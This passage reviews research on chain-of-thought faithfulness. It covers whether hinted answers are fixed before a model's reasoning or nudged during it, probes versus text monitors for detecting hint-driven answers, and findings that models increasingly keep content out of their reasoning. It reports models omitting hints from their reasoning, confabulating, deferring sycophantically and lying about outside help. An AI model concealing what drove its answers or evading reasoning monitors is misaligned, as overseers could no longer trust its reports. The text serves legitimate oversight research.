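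For the question about the mound builders, post-hoc reasoning would mean that the model's answer, Hohokam, is fixed before it writes anything about maize or squash. Nudged reasoning would mean that the professor's opinion makes the model slightly more likely to recall facts that fit the Hohokam, and slightly less likely to question them. If the reasoning is faithful but doesn't mention the professor, those facts lead the model to Hohokam, and the written reasoning omits only why the model recalled them.

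To test whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning or shifts during it, researchers can decode the answer from the model's activations, steer the model, or resample its reasoning. Resampling means letting the model continue many times from a chosen point in its reasoning and counting the answers.

| Account | Decoding | Steering | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | A probe can read the final answer before the reasoning starts | Changing the early signal changes the answer, whatever the reasoning contains | With the hint in place, the hinted answer is about equally common from every starting point |
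| Nudged reasoning | Probes do poorly at first and improve as the reasoning goes on | No early signal decides the answer | The hinted answer becomes more common sentence by sentence |
| Faithfulness without mention | Activations carry signs of the hint while the text does not mention it | Pushing the reasoning off course changes the answer through the text | Hinted reasoning shifts the answer even after the hint is gone |

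Post-hoc and nudged reasoning conflict because the answer is fixed before the reasoning in the first and shifted during it in the second. The idea that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint is compatible with nudged reasoning. It conflicts with post-hoc reasoning only if the written reasoning has no influence on the answer.

Before the reasoning starts, a model's activations depend only on the prompt, so they are the same every time the model answers it. If repeated samples end in different answers, the prompt fixes at most the probability of each answer.

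### Answers that probes can read in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, had five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models reason step by step before answering yes-or-no questions from four tasks. For each task, the researchers built a probe from activations at the last token before the reasoning, subtracting the average for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers. They shuffled which answer was A and which was B so that the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

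They also tested how much the answer depended on the reasoning. They took 50 correct responses per model and task and replaced the reasoning with either three dots or a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer.

| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed without the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
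| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The ranges cover the five models. The probes were weakest on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

Qwen2.5-7B got 13% of the anachronism questions wrong, yet the AUC for predicting its answers from its activations was 1.000 after rounding, so the probe must have predicted its mistakes too. This suggests the probe detected the model's choice and not just the correct answer. A probe that detected only the correct answer could also do well on such questions, since the two usually match, but it would miss the model's mistakes.

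Removing the reasoning is a less useful test of timing, because a model that gives the same answer without its reasoning may have chosen the answer early or worked it out at the last moment. On logical deduction, Qwen2.5-3B never changed its answer when the reasoning was removed, but the early probe had an AUC of only 0.69.

The anachronism results also show that an answer can be predictable without being firm. The models hardly needed their reasoning on this task, but they switched away from the correct answer more than half of the time after misleading reasoning. Their early answer seems to be a default that contrary text can change.

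Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations at every token after the prompt. For every model and task, this flipped answers more often than adding random directions of the same length. When the steered answer was wrong, the reasoning often failed in one of two ways. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the answer. For example, when one model was steered toward calling an implausible sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. Another model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

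In a sample of 200 steered wrong answers, a judge model found 47 cases of confabulation, 40 of non-entailment and 108 of confusion, in which the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. Confusion became more common as the steering got stronger.

Both patterns could also occur without an answer fixed in advance. Cox and colleagues point out that they kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so the steering could have caused non-entailment by acting directly on the answer words. In confabulation, the altered reasoning supports the altered answer, so the model may have drawn the answer from that reasoning. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would help separate these possibilities.

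The results also differed for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The early probe had an AUC above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than steering in random directions did.

#### Deciding to use a tool

Two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, do show early signals for a different kind of choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether these models would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

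Decisions about tool use are a favourable case for early decoding because they often require little thought. Some prompts offer no tools, and in others the tools plainly don't fit the request.

Steering along this direction at the highest strength flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, whereas a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it cannot play music, but when steered toward using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it otherwise would not have. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of these 62 cases, and in 53 they found that the model had invented facts or user intentions to support the call. The steering again continued throughout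 the response, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the decision but not that the decision was final before the reasoning.

Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and then recovered. Mirtaheri and Belkin found a similar U-shaped curve when they used probes to recover a hint. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, but the dip may partly reflect where the information is stored. Each of their probes reads a single token, and a token in the middle of a sentence may contain little information about the decision even if earlier tokens still encode it.

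#### A default that reasoning rarely overturns

A small study by Jo (2026), *Committed Before Reasoning*, suggests that a default answer can survive long reasoning. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, although the car has to be there to be washed. Nine of the ten responses that recommended driving came when the model reasoned at length.

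Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the model recommended walking or driving, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, including five of the six that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated text it answered "walk" only 17% of the time. At the start of the 16 responses that recommended walking, it answered "walk" for only 6, so the evidence better supports a default late in the response than one fixed at the beginning. The oracle is also unreliable. On the recommendation itself, it was right in 11 of 16 cases when the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 when the question was open.

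These experiments suggest that models often have a default answer before they reason, but none of them used a hint, and a hinted answer has to displace that default.

### Hinted reasoning without the hint

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, proposed the term "nudged reasoning" after testing hints. They had DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answer MMLU questions, each 100 times with Chua and Evans's professor hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the wrong answer it named by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

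They cut each chain of thought after its first sentence, pasted that sentence into the model's response to the plain prompt, and let the model continue 100 times. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The method resembles activation patching, except that it moves text between runs instead of activations.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the hinted reasoning, even though the hint itself had been removed. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. The word "Wait", which the model often uses when it starts to reconsider, appeared 30% less often in the hinted responses.

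A small bias can have a large effect if it applies at many steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chain of thought contains 15 points, each favouring either Mississippian or Hohokam, and that the majority decides the answer. If each point has a 35% chance of favouring Hohokam, the model answers Hohokam about 11% of the time. If a hint raises that chance to 45%, the model answers Hohokam about 35% of the time. No single step would look unusual, so a monitor searching for one false or suspicious sentence might find nothing.

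The experiment shows that much of the hint's effect comes through the written reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about when the model settled on the answer. Even if the model had chosen Hohokam before writing anything and then built a case for it, the same model without the hint would become more likely to answer Hohokam as it was given more of that case. The selection also contributes to the rise, because every chosen chain of thought ends in the hinted answer. Reasoning written without a hint that reached the same wrong answer would show a rising curve too, and comparing the two curves would show how much of the shape comes from the hint.

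The drop in the use of "Wait" is ambiguous for a similar reason. A hint may make the model less likely to reconsider at each step, or the answer may already have been fixed, leaving less to reconsider.

Macar and colleagues add that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which they take as support for biased but genuine reasoning. But a hint could fix the answer on a few questions and have no effect on the rest, so this rate is weak evidence about the cases where a hint succeeds. Counting the hinted answers among the 100 hinted responses to each question would be more informative. If the model gives the hinted answer in 40 of them, for example, the prompt cannot have fixed the answer.

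#### The same approach to résumés

Macar and colleagues also looked for nudges in hiring decisions, using Karvonen and Marks's prompts with Qwen3-8B. They resampled the model's reasoning from each sentence to estimate how kinds of remark changed the chance of an interview. Calling a candidate overqualified lowered the chance, and mentioning strengths unrelated to the job often did too. Remarks that helped candidates tended to be more common when the résumé had a Black woman's name than when it had a White man's, although the correlation was modest (0.25).

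In a separate statistical analysis, the remarks in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these two groups. This probably overstates their causal role, because the analysis records which kinds of remark appear, and some remarks only report a decision that earlier text has already determined. For example, the researchers note that "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always precedes a rejection but has almost no effect of its own.

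### Sentences that turn the answer

Resampling with the hint still in the prompt is a more direct test of timing, and Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, did this for four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions that they usually got right without pressure. Before each question, a user talked about personal worries or experiences, and then suggested a wrong answer. For every sentence $s_k$ in the reasoning, Duszenko compared the model's accuracy when it continued from just before the sentence and from just after it:

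$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \text{accuracy}(s_1 \ldots s_{k-1}) - \text{accuracy}(s_1 \ldots s_k).$$

Each accuracy is measured over 20 continuations. A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if it lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, and a correct anchor if it raises accuracy by at least as much.

In one example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are typical of tectonic plate boundaries. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, and the model at first assigns it about 220 times the probability of the user's answer. The fifth sentence of the model's reasoning mentions the tsunami and favors the user's answer, which then becomes about 11 times as probable as the right one.

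Duszenko examined 509 responses from the Llama-based model. Of the 101 that agreed with the user, 87% contained at least one turning point where the model's chance of answering correctly changed sharply, most often 5% to 15% of the way through. The user's suggestion was present throughout, so these changes are good evidence that the prompt did not fix the answer.

Only 13% of the 408 correct responses contained a strong anchor. Duszenko infers that sycophantic reasoning depends on a few essential sentences, while correct reasoning is spread over many. But the difference may largely reflect the model's starting point. It resisted the user in about 80% of these conversations, so its chance of answering correctly was usually high from the beginning. That chance had little room to rise by 50 points in a correct response, but had to fall a long way in a sycophantic one.

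The number of anchors also fits poorly with the idea that each one commits the model to an answer. There were 1,462 sycophantic anchors, almost three per response on average, although most responses ended with the correct answer. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points several times unless it recovers in between, so the model may change direction repeatedly, with the anchors marking those changes.

Probes showed a similar pattern of timing, but less clearly. Their accuracy was 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the anchors, compared with 50% for guessing. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. However, 68% is well above guessing, so in some models the outcome is already partly predictable at the end of the prompt. Some of the later signal is also visible in the text. A classifier based on word counts did about as well as the probes for the 7-billion-parameter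 Qwen model and better for Falcon, though much worse for the Llama-based model.

The sudden turns here and the gradual rise in *Thought Branches* may differ because the studies examined different kinds of responses. Macar and colleagues kept only reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Duszenko also included responses that openly deferred to the user, and the word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones. A sentence that openly accepts the user's suggestion would likely change the answer at once, while an unmentioned hint has to act through the facts and arguments the model selects.

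Sudden changes also occur without hints. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each answer after every reasoning step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change the answer's probability, and stopping the reasoning at this point shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy. Neither post-hoc nor nudged reasoning describes these cases, because the reasoning first determines the answer and then becomes redundant.

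### Whether leaving out the hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava accept that a hint can influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. They consider such reasoning incomplete, as any summary of a network's computation is, rather than unfaithful.

Their main evidence separates two routes from the hint to the answer, much as Vig and colleagues did for the word "nurse". Here, the reasoning text takes the place of an internal component:

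$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

A model writes reasoning $c$ for the plain prompt $x$ and reasoning $c_h$ for the hinted prompt $x_h$. The hint's direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer, $p_h$, when the prompt changes from $x$ to $x_h$ but the reasoning stays $c$. Its indirect effect is the change in $p_h$ when the reasoning changes from $c$ to $c_h$ but the prompt stays $x$. For example, if $p_h$ is 5% in the plain run, 25% with only the prompt changed and 45% with only the reasoning changed, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40.

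With the professor hint, the indirect effect, which acts through the reasoning, was positive for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4B on two sets and smaller for Llama-3-8B on two. Metadata tags had a mainly direct effect, while black squares acted mainly through the reasoning. For the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, metadata tags had a negative indirect effect, meaning the reasoning written with the tag made the tagged answer less likely.

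The logit lens also revealed words such as "professor" in the attention outputs of responses that never used them. These words appeared near the word "answer", at contrast words such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. This suggests that the hint remains active while the model reasons, though the lens alone can't show that the hint affects what the model writes.

These results show that the reasoning affects the answer. But an indirect effect doesn't rule out post-hoc reasoning, because reasoning written to defend a fixed answer can also influence the model's output. Cox and colleagues found that misleading text changed most answers on the anachronism task, even though probes could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance. Some of the reasoning in Zaman and Srivastava's study also states its answer outright, so the model could simply repeat it. The direct effect, by contrast,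 may understate the hint's influence in an ordinary hinted run, because the plain reasoning usually supports a different answer, which the hint has to overcome.

More importantly, text can lead to an answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Replacing Haiku's invented cosine of 0.8 would probably change its answer, so the text would pass a mediation test, but it would still mislead the reader about where the 0.8 came from.

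The best reply to Zaman and Srivastava is that their distinction holds, but incompleteness is still a serious fault. Monitoring a CoT requires knowing what caused the answer, so if the hint caused it, the hint is the most important thing the text could include. Mentioning a professor takes only a few words, so lack of space is not a good excuse for leaving it out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that learned during reinforcement learning to rely on hints in arithmetic problems but seldom mentioned them, and calls this "a completeness failure". Four changes to the training made the model mention the hint much more often. They also made its answer depend more on the hint as written in the reasoning and less on the hint in the prompt. Such omissions are therefore not an unavoidable result of summarising a complex computation.

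This reply doesn't refute Zaman and Srivastava's narrower point that silence about a hint doesn't prove unfaithfulness. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that mentioning a hint doesn't prove faithfulness either. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model a false expert opinion and selected questions on which it switched from the correct answer. About 73% of the reasoning traces they examined mentioned the expert. They ran seven patching tests to find out how the opinion worked, but none identified a small set of sites that controlled its effect. The hint may act at many places in a reasoning model, which would fit nudging, or the tests may have missed a more compact mechanism. Without knowing the mechanism, the researchers could not check whether the mentions described it correctly.

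### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that when a model settles on its answer depends strongly on how hard the question is. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on MMLU questions and on harder ones from GPQA. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and with a chain-of-thought monitor that read only the text so far.

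Their probe combines activations from all tokens up to that point. Ordinary single-token probes performed near chance, which supports the suspicion that the dip in the tool-use study is due to the token position being probed.

On MMLU, the probe could predict the answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA, both started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together. The researchers call reasoning performative if the model keeps deliberating in writing after it has internally settled on an answer. They measure this by the difference between how the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy change during the reasoning. A value near zero means that the answer becomes predictable from the text about as fast as from the activations.

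| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

GPT-OSS shows a smaller contrast between easy and hard questions, so even on hard questions the written reasoning may lag behind the model's internal answer. On MMLU, the final answer was easier to predict early in the reasoning of the full DeepSeek-R1 than in that of smaller related models, probably because the larger model can recall more answers without working them out.

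In one MMLU example, the probe predicted at the start, with more than 90% confidence, that DeepSeek-R1 would choose a particular meaning of "New World Order". The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In another, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe at first predicted the answer for Python 2. The model then wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both its written conclusion and the probe's prediction changed.

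Moments of reconsideration like this were about half as frequent in responses where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step compared with 0.045). This suggests they often reflect real uncertainty. It also supports the alternative reading of the drop in "Wait" under a hint, since settled answers involve less reconsideration even without a hint.

### How far the accounts conflict

The main studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the timing.

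| Study | Models | Task | Hint | When the answer appears to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 1.5–9B | Yes-or-no judgements | None | Usually before the reasoning, less so for logical deduction |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Reasoning, 4B and 9B | Whether to call a tool | None | Mostly before the reasoning |
| Boppana and colleagues | Reasoning, mainly 120B and 671B | MMLU and GPQA | None | Early on MMLU, later on GPQA |
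| Macar and colleagues | Reasoning, 14B | MMLU | Professor | Gradually |
| Duszenko | Reasoning, 1.5–8B | School science | User's suggestion | At certain sentences, often early |
| Zaman and Srivastava | Mostly instruction-tuned, 3–70B | Multi-step questions | Professor, metadata, black squares | Not measured |

The results can all be true, because the evidence for early answers comes from prompts without hints, while the evidence for gradual or sudden shifts comes mostly from prompts with them. A model may have a firm default answer on easy questions that most hints don't change, so that hints succeed mainly on questions where the default is weak. Researchers who select cases where the hint succeeded would then mostly see answers that were still open when the reasoning began. This explanation is plausible, but it needs a test that first measures the strength of the default and then adds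 the hint to the same questions.

How much early or intermediate answers causally affect the final answer also varies between models. In an experiment reported in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the direction of the answer token from a model's activations changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, 38% for a DeepSeek model of the same size on logic puzzles, and 55% for a larger DeepSeek model on the same puzzles.

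For any one hinted response, either the model would have given the hinted answer however the reasoning went, or a different sentence in the reasoning could have changed the answer. Duszenko's resampling favours the second possibility for small models under social pressure. Zaman and Srivastava found a strong direct effect for metadata tags, which leaves more room for the first. A single model could therefore justify an already fixed answer after one kind of hint and be swayed during its reasoning by another.

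## Detecting hint-driven answers with probes

In ordinary use, there is no run without the hint to compare with, and the model's written reasoning may not mention the hint. But a hint can change the answer only by changing the model's activations, so a probe of those activations might detect hint-driven answers that a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor misses.

CoT monitors also seem likely to become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published in December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems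 that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave things out in real use.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by studying how developers build models. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get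 harder as models grow. Neither study is about hints, but a model that can do more without writing has less need to write down the step where a hint mattered.

### Questions, labels and a filter

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on the open-weight models Qwen3-8B (in its thinking mode), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and AQuA (algebra). They used 3,200 questions from each set for training and 800 others for testing, except for ARC-Challenge. That set is smaller, so they used 800 for training and 200 for testing.

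Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once for each option with a hint naming that option. A question with four options therefore produced four hinted cases. The hint was an expert's view, a prefilled answer or a metadata tag. The models always chose the most likely next token, so their answers did not vary by chance. Each hinted case was labelled motivated, aligned or resistant by comparing its answer with the model's answer to the same question without a hint.

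Mirtaheri and Belkin wanted to know what probes can detect when the text doesn't reveal the hint's influence. For the expert and metadata hints, they dropped every response whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They checked a sample with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and found that the filter had caught nearly all the responses that mentioned the hint. They did not filter responses to the prefilled answer, so the reasoning in those responses may mention that answer openly.

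The filter is reasonable for the research question, but it makes the results harder to apply. A probe that runs before the reasoning would have to handle all responses, because nobody yet knows which ones will mention the hint. Each probe was also trained and tested on one model, one question set and one kind of hint, so the results don't show whether a probe trained on expert hints would detect the effect of a metadata tag.

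### The Recursive Feature Machine

A linear probe scores an activation by its position along one direction. Mirtaheri and Belkin instead used a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which scores an activation by its similarity to training examples and learns which directions should count towards similarity. It defines the similarity of two activation vectors $x$ and $x'$ as

$$K_M(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x - x')^\top M\,(x - x')}\right).$$

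Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number $L$ sets how quickly it falls. The matrix $M$ sets how much a difference in each direction counts, and at the start all directions count equally. Training then repeats three steps:

1. **Fit a score.** The score of a vector is a weighted sum of its similarities to the $N$ training examples, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K_M(x_i, x)$. The method chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ so that the scores match the labels, with a penalty on extreme weights.
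2. **Find the directions that matter.** At each training example, it calculates the gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$, the direction in which a small change would alter the score most.
3. **Update the matrix.** It averages these gradients into a new matrix, $M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$, and returns to the first step.

Suppose activations had only two directions, and only the first related to the label. The fitted score would change mostly along the first direction, so the new matrix might give it a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.01. Because of the square root, a difference of 1 along the second direction would now count as only 0.1. Two activations that differ mainly along the second direction would therefore look similar in the next round.

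Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds and chose the settings on a separate fifth of the training data. The RFM beat a linear probe in most comparisons, most clearly before the reasoning. It was still better at the end of the reasoning for Qwen and Gemma, but linear probes did better for Llama. A more flexible probe can find signals that a linear one misses, including signals that only accompany hint-following.

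### Recovering the hint

The first of the three tasks was to identify the option named in the hint from the model's activations. At the last token of the reasoning, the probes' accuracy was above 86% for Qwen and Gemma on every question set and with every kind of hint, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for Llama but still well above chance. The probes also worked when the model had rejected the hint, so they were not simply reading the answer the model was about to give.

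Mirtaheri and Belkin measured probe accuracy at different points in Qwen's reasoning on MMLU questions with an expert hint. At layer 20, accuracy was 0.99 at the start, fell to near chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hinted option as it approaches its answer. The high values at both ends are not very surprising, though, because the model has just read the hint at the start and is about to choose a letter at the end.

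The hint may still have an effect during the dip in the middle, because later tokens can attend to it in the prompt. Part of the dip may also come from each probe reading a single token, as with the similar dip for tool use. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes to follow signs of harmful output through the reasoning of seven models. When their probe read one token at a time, its estimated probability changed by an average of 0.26 from each token to the next.

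Recovering the hinted letter from a model's activations does not show that the hint influenced the answer, because the letter is also in the activations when the hint did not change the answer.

### Detection before the reasoning

The next task was predicting, from the last token before the reasoning, whether the model would switch to the hinted answer. The model has produced no output at this point, so the probe has to separate motivated cases from both aligned and resistant ones. Average AUCs across question sets or kinds of hint ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. These probes used activations from the last layer, and accuracy generally rose with depth in all three models.

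A probe with an AUC in this range does clearly better than guessing but would be unreliable for flagging individual cases. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.65 that wrongly flags 5% of the non-motivated cases catches only about 14% of the motivated ones. With an AUC of 0.82, it catches about 36%. Mirtaheri and Belkin propose using such probes as a quick first check that could save the compute needed to generate a rationalization. With AUCs this low, a developer would either miss most motivated cases or interrupt a good deal of sound reasoning.

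The result is consistent with the model committing to an answer early, the idea Mirtaheri and Belkin use to motivate the experiment. But a probe can also succeed if the prompt only makes a switch more likely.

### Detection after the reasoning

Resistant cases are easy to recognise once the model has answered, so the remaining task is to separate motivated cases from aligned ones. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared their probes on this task with a CoT monitor based on GPT-5-nano. The monitor received the hinted prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint. It judged whether the model would probably have answered differently without the hint, and gave a score between 0 and 1.

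Probes that read the end of the reasoning had a much higher AUC than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, and a slightly higher one for Llama. When applied before the reasoning began, probes trained on the same distinction did about as well as the monitor, although the monitor had the whole text. In one science question, Qwen answered A to the plain prompt and B when a metadata tag named B. Qwen defended B in its reasoning without mentioning the tag. The monitor judged the answer unmotivated, but the probe gave it a score of 0.954.

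The comparison favours the probes. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled cases with the same kind of question and hint, while the monitor had only its instructions. The filter also removed the cases easiest for a monitor, where the reasoning mentions an expert or a tag. GPT-5-nano is also a weak monitor by current standards; OpenAI's evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability* use GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort.

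#### What a stronger monitor might change

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared several kinds of probe with three language models that judged the reasoning. Although the task was to predict harmful responses, the comparison gives some idea of how much a better monitor helps.

| Detector | Average AUC over seven models |
|---|---|
| Judge: Qwen3-8B | 0.77 |
| Judge: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.81 |
| Judge: Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.82 |
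| Probe on the last token | 0.86 |
| Probe on all tokens, keeping the strongest signals | 0.96 |

The probes in the table were trained on the tested models' own responses. Both larger judges beat the smallest one on all seven models, by about 4 to 6 points on average. A similar gain on hints would put the monitor ahead of the probes that run before the reasoning. It might also close the small gap for Llama, but would be less likely to reverse the results for Qwen and Gemma. The probes could improve too, because Mirtaheri and Belkin used a single token, which was by far the weaker method in this comparison.

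A stronger monitor might gain more on hints than on harmful responses, because it could work out the right answer itself. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly without hints, and hints succeed equally often on all of them. In aligned cases, the hinted answer is the model's own, so it is right 80% of the time. In motivated cases, it is right only about 7% of the time, because most hints that change the model's answer change it from a correct one. Someone with an answer key could separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.87 without reading any reasoning. If the model's accuracy without hints is 60%, the AUC is about 0.73. GPT-5-nano may already use the correctness of the hinted answer to some extent, but a monitor that answers the questions more reliably could use it better.

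Evidence from similar tasks suggests that correctness matters. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) studied 1,303 explanations that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Treating every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUC of about 0.70. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, reached 0.78 overall, with 0.83 among correct answers and only 0.68 among wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that whether the answer was right may also have influenced the human labellers.

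On wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge's scores and a probe's scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05), and using both was modestly better than using the judge alone. This is a reason to combine the two methods, though the result comes from only 144 explanations by one model.

#### Reading the text through the activations

A probe at the end of the reasoning may succeed by detecting words the model has already written, as some of the probes for sycophancy do. A fair comparison would include a classifier trained on the text with the same labels. For some models, such a classifier matched or outperformed Duszenko's probes.

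*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports the same problem in larger models, including Kimi K3. After a model answered a question containing a hint, it was asked about outside help, and probes had to distinguish deceptive replies from honest ones. On most of the larger models tested, one type of probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and at most 7% of the honest replies. On two small models, false alarm rates ranged from 20% to 97%. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the conversation improved the probes, but that reasoning mentioned the hint in 98% to 100% of deceptive cases and only 60% to 74% of honest ones, so part of the improvement may have come from detecting the mention. These probes also look for lies about the hint, which are easier to define than the hint's influence on an answer.

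### Whether the probe only detects doubt

Even a probe that ignores the text might detect only how unsure the model is, since hints work better on hard questions.

In a toy case, each question has four options and is paired with four hints, one for each option. The model is sure about half of the questions, and on those it always keeps the answer it gives without a hint. On the rest it is unsure and always follows the hint.

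| Question | Aligned cases | Resistant cases | Motivated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose a probe gives every case from an unsure question a score of 1 and every other case a score of 0. All motivated cases and half of the aligned cases would score 1, and the other aligned cases would score 0. A random motivated case would then score higher than a random aligned case half of the time and tie with it otherwise. Since a tie counts as half a win, the AUC would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

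The probe does even better at separating motivated cases from all the others. Each pair of questions has five other cases, two aligned and three resistant. The probe scores the motivated cases above the four that come from the sure question and ties them with the fifth, so the AUC is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Yet the probe has no information about the hint. It gives the same score to all four versions of a question, including the one where the hint matches the answer the model would have given anyway.

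If the model is unsure on a share $u$ of the questions, the two values become

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{aligned}} = 1 - \frac{u}{2}, \qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{all others}} = 1 - \frac{u}{8 - 6u}.$$

With 80% unsure questions, they fall to 0.60 and 0.75. A hint that sways the model on more questions should therefore make a probe that detects doubt perform worse. The prefilled answer was the strongest of the three hints and the metadata tag the weakest, so comparing them gives a rough check. If the probes separate motivated from aligned cases equally well for both hints, doubt is less likely to be the whole explanation.

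Real models are less tidy than the toy case, but 0.9 is higher than the 0.65 to 0.82 that Mirtaheri and Belkin found for the same distinction before the reasoning, so their results are not evidence against this explanation. The information is also likely to be available where they apply their probes. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes an established kind of probe that uses the activations immediately after a question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), probes could decode a problem's difficulty at every layer.

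Doubt might be even easier to detect after the reasoning, because the last layer just before the answer determines the probability of each letter, and a model may be less confident in an answer it adopted from a hint. The probability of the chosen letter would be a simple baseline that the probes would need to outperform.

#### How much doubt could explain

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how strongly doubt affects switching. They put questions on medicine, economics and business to seven models, sampling most models' answers 100 times. For each question they calculated the entropy

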